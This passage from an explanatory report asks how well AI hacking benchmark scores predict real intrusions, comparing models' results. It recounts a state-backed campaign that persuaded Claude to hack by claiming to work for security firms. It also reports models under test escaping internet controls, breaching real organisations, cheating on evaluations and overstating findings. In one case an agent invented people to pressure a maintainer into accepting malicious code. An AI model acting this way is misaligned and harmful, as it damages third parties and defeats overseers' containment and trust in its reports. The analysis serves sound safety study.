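The change on AISI's Zero Energy network was even larger, from no successes to success in every completed run. Someone who saw only the single-skill results might have expected a modest improvement.

Percentages exaggerate the contrast, however, because a model that already succeeds 94% of the time can gain at most six percentage points. Odds are a fairer comparison. Astra's odds of success were 3.9 times Sol's on CyScenarioBench and 3.5 times Sol's on FrontierCyber. Multiplying Sol's odds on the single-skill tests by 3.9 would raise its 94% to about 98% and its 85% to about 96%. Astra scored 100% on both. It may therefore have improved on Sol in these two skills as much as it did on the harder tests, or more, but the size of the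 improvement can't be measured because 100% is the maximum score.

This explanation doesn't work for evasion. The same increase in odds would have raised Sol's evasion score from 51% to about 80%, but Astra scored only 52%. Yet Astra's success rate was more than double Sol's on CyScenarioBench, whose networks have monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Sol must have failed many of those scenarios for reasons other than poor evasion, unless Irregular's evasion challenges measure skills the scenarios rarely require.

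The comparison of Sol and Astra shows that small gains on a nearly saturated test do not always mean small gains on harder tasks. But two models are too few to measure how closely the tests are related, because a straight line fits any two points. Astra is also Sol's direct successor from the same company, so it probably improved in many ways at once, and the comparison can't show which improvement mattered.

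### Models tested on both challenges and networks

No published study appears to have correlated challenge scores with results on simulated networks or real targets across a large number of models. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) comes close by testing models on both separate challenges and cyber ranges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and alias1, a model from Alias Robotics, each succeeded on 50% of the ranges, compared with 30% for the older alias0.

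Sonnet 4.5 completed half of one set of ranges and scored 60% on Cybench, so its results on ranges and challenges look similar. But it never finished The Last Ones, a harder range that no model finished before Mythos Preview. Range results, like challenge scores, therefore depend on which test is used.

AISI's results allow a small comparison between its expert-level challenges and The Last Ones:

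| Model | Success rate, expert tier | Complete runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |

The two models with nearly equal challenge scores did equally well on the network, and a weaker model did worse. This is consistent with challenge scores predicting network results, but the difference between three successes in ten and none could easily be chance. GLM-5.2 is an exception, because it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on separate challenges but not on the network.

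Once models saturate a suite, their scores on it can't predict which of them will get further in an attack. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have a corrected score of 100% on Cybench, but in AISI's tests Mythos Preview got six steps further on The Last Ones, on average.

A larger study would face the same difficulty, which statisticians call restriction of range. If nearly all the models score close to 100%, their scores can't be strongly correlated with anything. Including old models would solve this, but almost every ability of language models improved between 2023 and 2026, so mathematics scores would probably correlate with hacking results too. A convincing study would have to compare models of similar age on challenges that still separate them, and run each model many times on several networks.

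### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Challenge scores are supposed to predict real intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of intrusions in which a model did most of the work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

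The attackers built software that divided an operation into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude examined the targets' systems, found and exploited flaws, moved through the networks and sorted stolen data by value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

People chose the targets and persuaded Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security companies. They also decided when to move from examining a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. These times don't measure how important each one's work was, because a person can save an operation by spending ten minutes rejecting a bad plan.

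Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the grader does this by rejecting any string that isn't the flag. Challenge scores can therefore leave out how often a model wrongly reports success.

Anthropic did not say which Claude model the group used. Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of that month, scored 60% on Cybench, so an earlier model probably scored lower. Someone who saw such a score could have expected the model to manage many of the individual tasks and make plenty of errors, which is roughly what happened. The Last Ones would have been more misleading, because no model finished it until April 2026, seven months after the campaign, even though it has no defenders.

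Several differences could explain this. People made the key decisions, and the attackers did not need complete control of a network to steal something useful. They also had many targets, and a model that usually fails can still be useful to an attacker who doesn't need to breach a particular target. For example, an attacker with a 15% chance against each of 30 independent targets would succeed against four or five on average, and would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

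Anthropic said at the time that its own evaluations had shown hacking ability doubling every six months. It had expected attackers to make more use of AI, but not so quickly at scale, so the evaluations had correctly indicated the trend but not its timing.

Later cases suggest that AI has also helped less experienced attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that they included a Russia-aligned group's espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a workshop that Chinese undergraduates ran to produce exploits. CyberScoop concludes from the report that state-sponsored hackers have lost their skill advantage over lone criminals. The report includes only cases that Anthropic detected among users of its own models and chose to publish, so it can't show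 how common such attackers are or how often they fail.

### Breaches by models under test

In 2026, models also attacked real systems during evaluations, though no one had told them to. These cases are closer to what challenge scores are meant to measure, because no person was directing the attacks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real attack from July. During internal cyber evaluations, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The main model involved was an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. Small (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". "Hardened" is OpenAI's own description, partly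 of its own systems.

Sol's high scores for attacking networks and exploiting flaws suggested that a similar model could handle the technical parts of such a breach. Its results on complete attacks, in CyScenarioBench and Zero Energy, were much less alarming. But the incident involved a different model, which may not have had similar ability despite its similar scale. Several agents also worked together and could look for the weakest route. Because OpenAI ran many agents, one breach could have occurred even if the model usually fails.

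Siddik also reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models working on capture-the-flag challenges in another company's environment reached the public internet and got into real organisations' systems. The instructions had described the environment as an offline simulation. This is direct evidence that some of the skills models use on challenges also work on real targets, but without a count of attempts, it doesn't show how often. Siddik treats both companies' accounts as preliminary because they come from organisations involved in the events.

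AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI carried out the runs in July 2026, using seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are not general rates for the models, because AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which made the task seem impossible without leaving the permitted area.

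A success rate on challenges could not have predicted that agents would do this, because it measures ability, not what a model will do unprompted. Audits of cheating came closer to predicting it, since AISI had already caught Sol trying to cheat in some evaluation runs, and OpenAI says the models in the Hugging Face breach were trying to cheat on their test.

In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who became suspicious and refused the code. Capture-the-flag challenges rarely require a model to win a stranger's trust, so even a perfect score would have been little help in predicting whether the agent would succeed. AISI found no resulting harm, but it considers the margin narrow in several of the cases because a vigilant person, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the agent.
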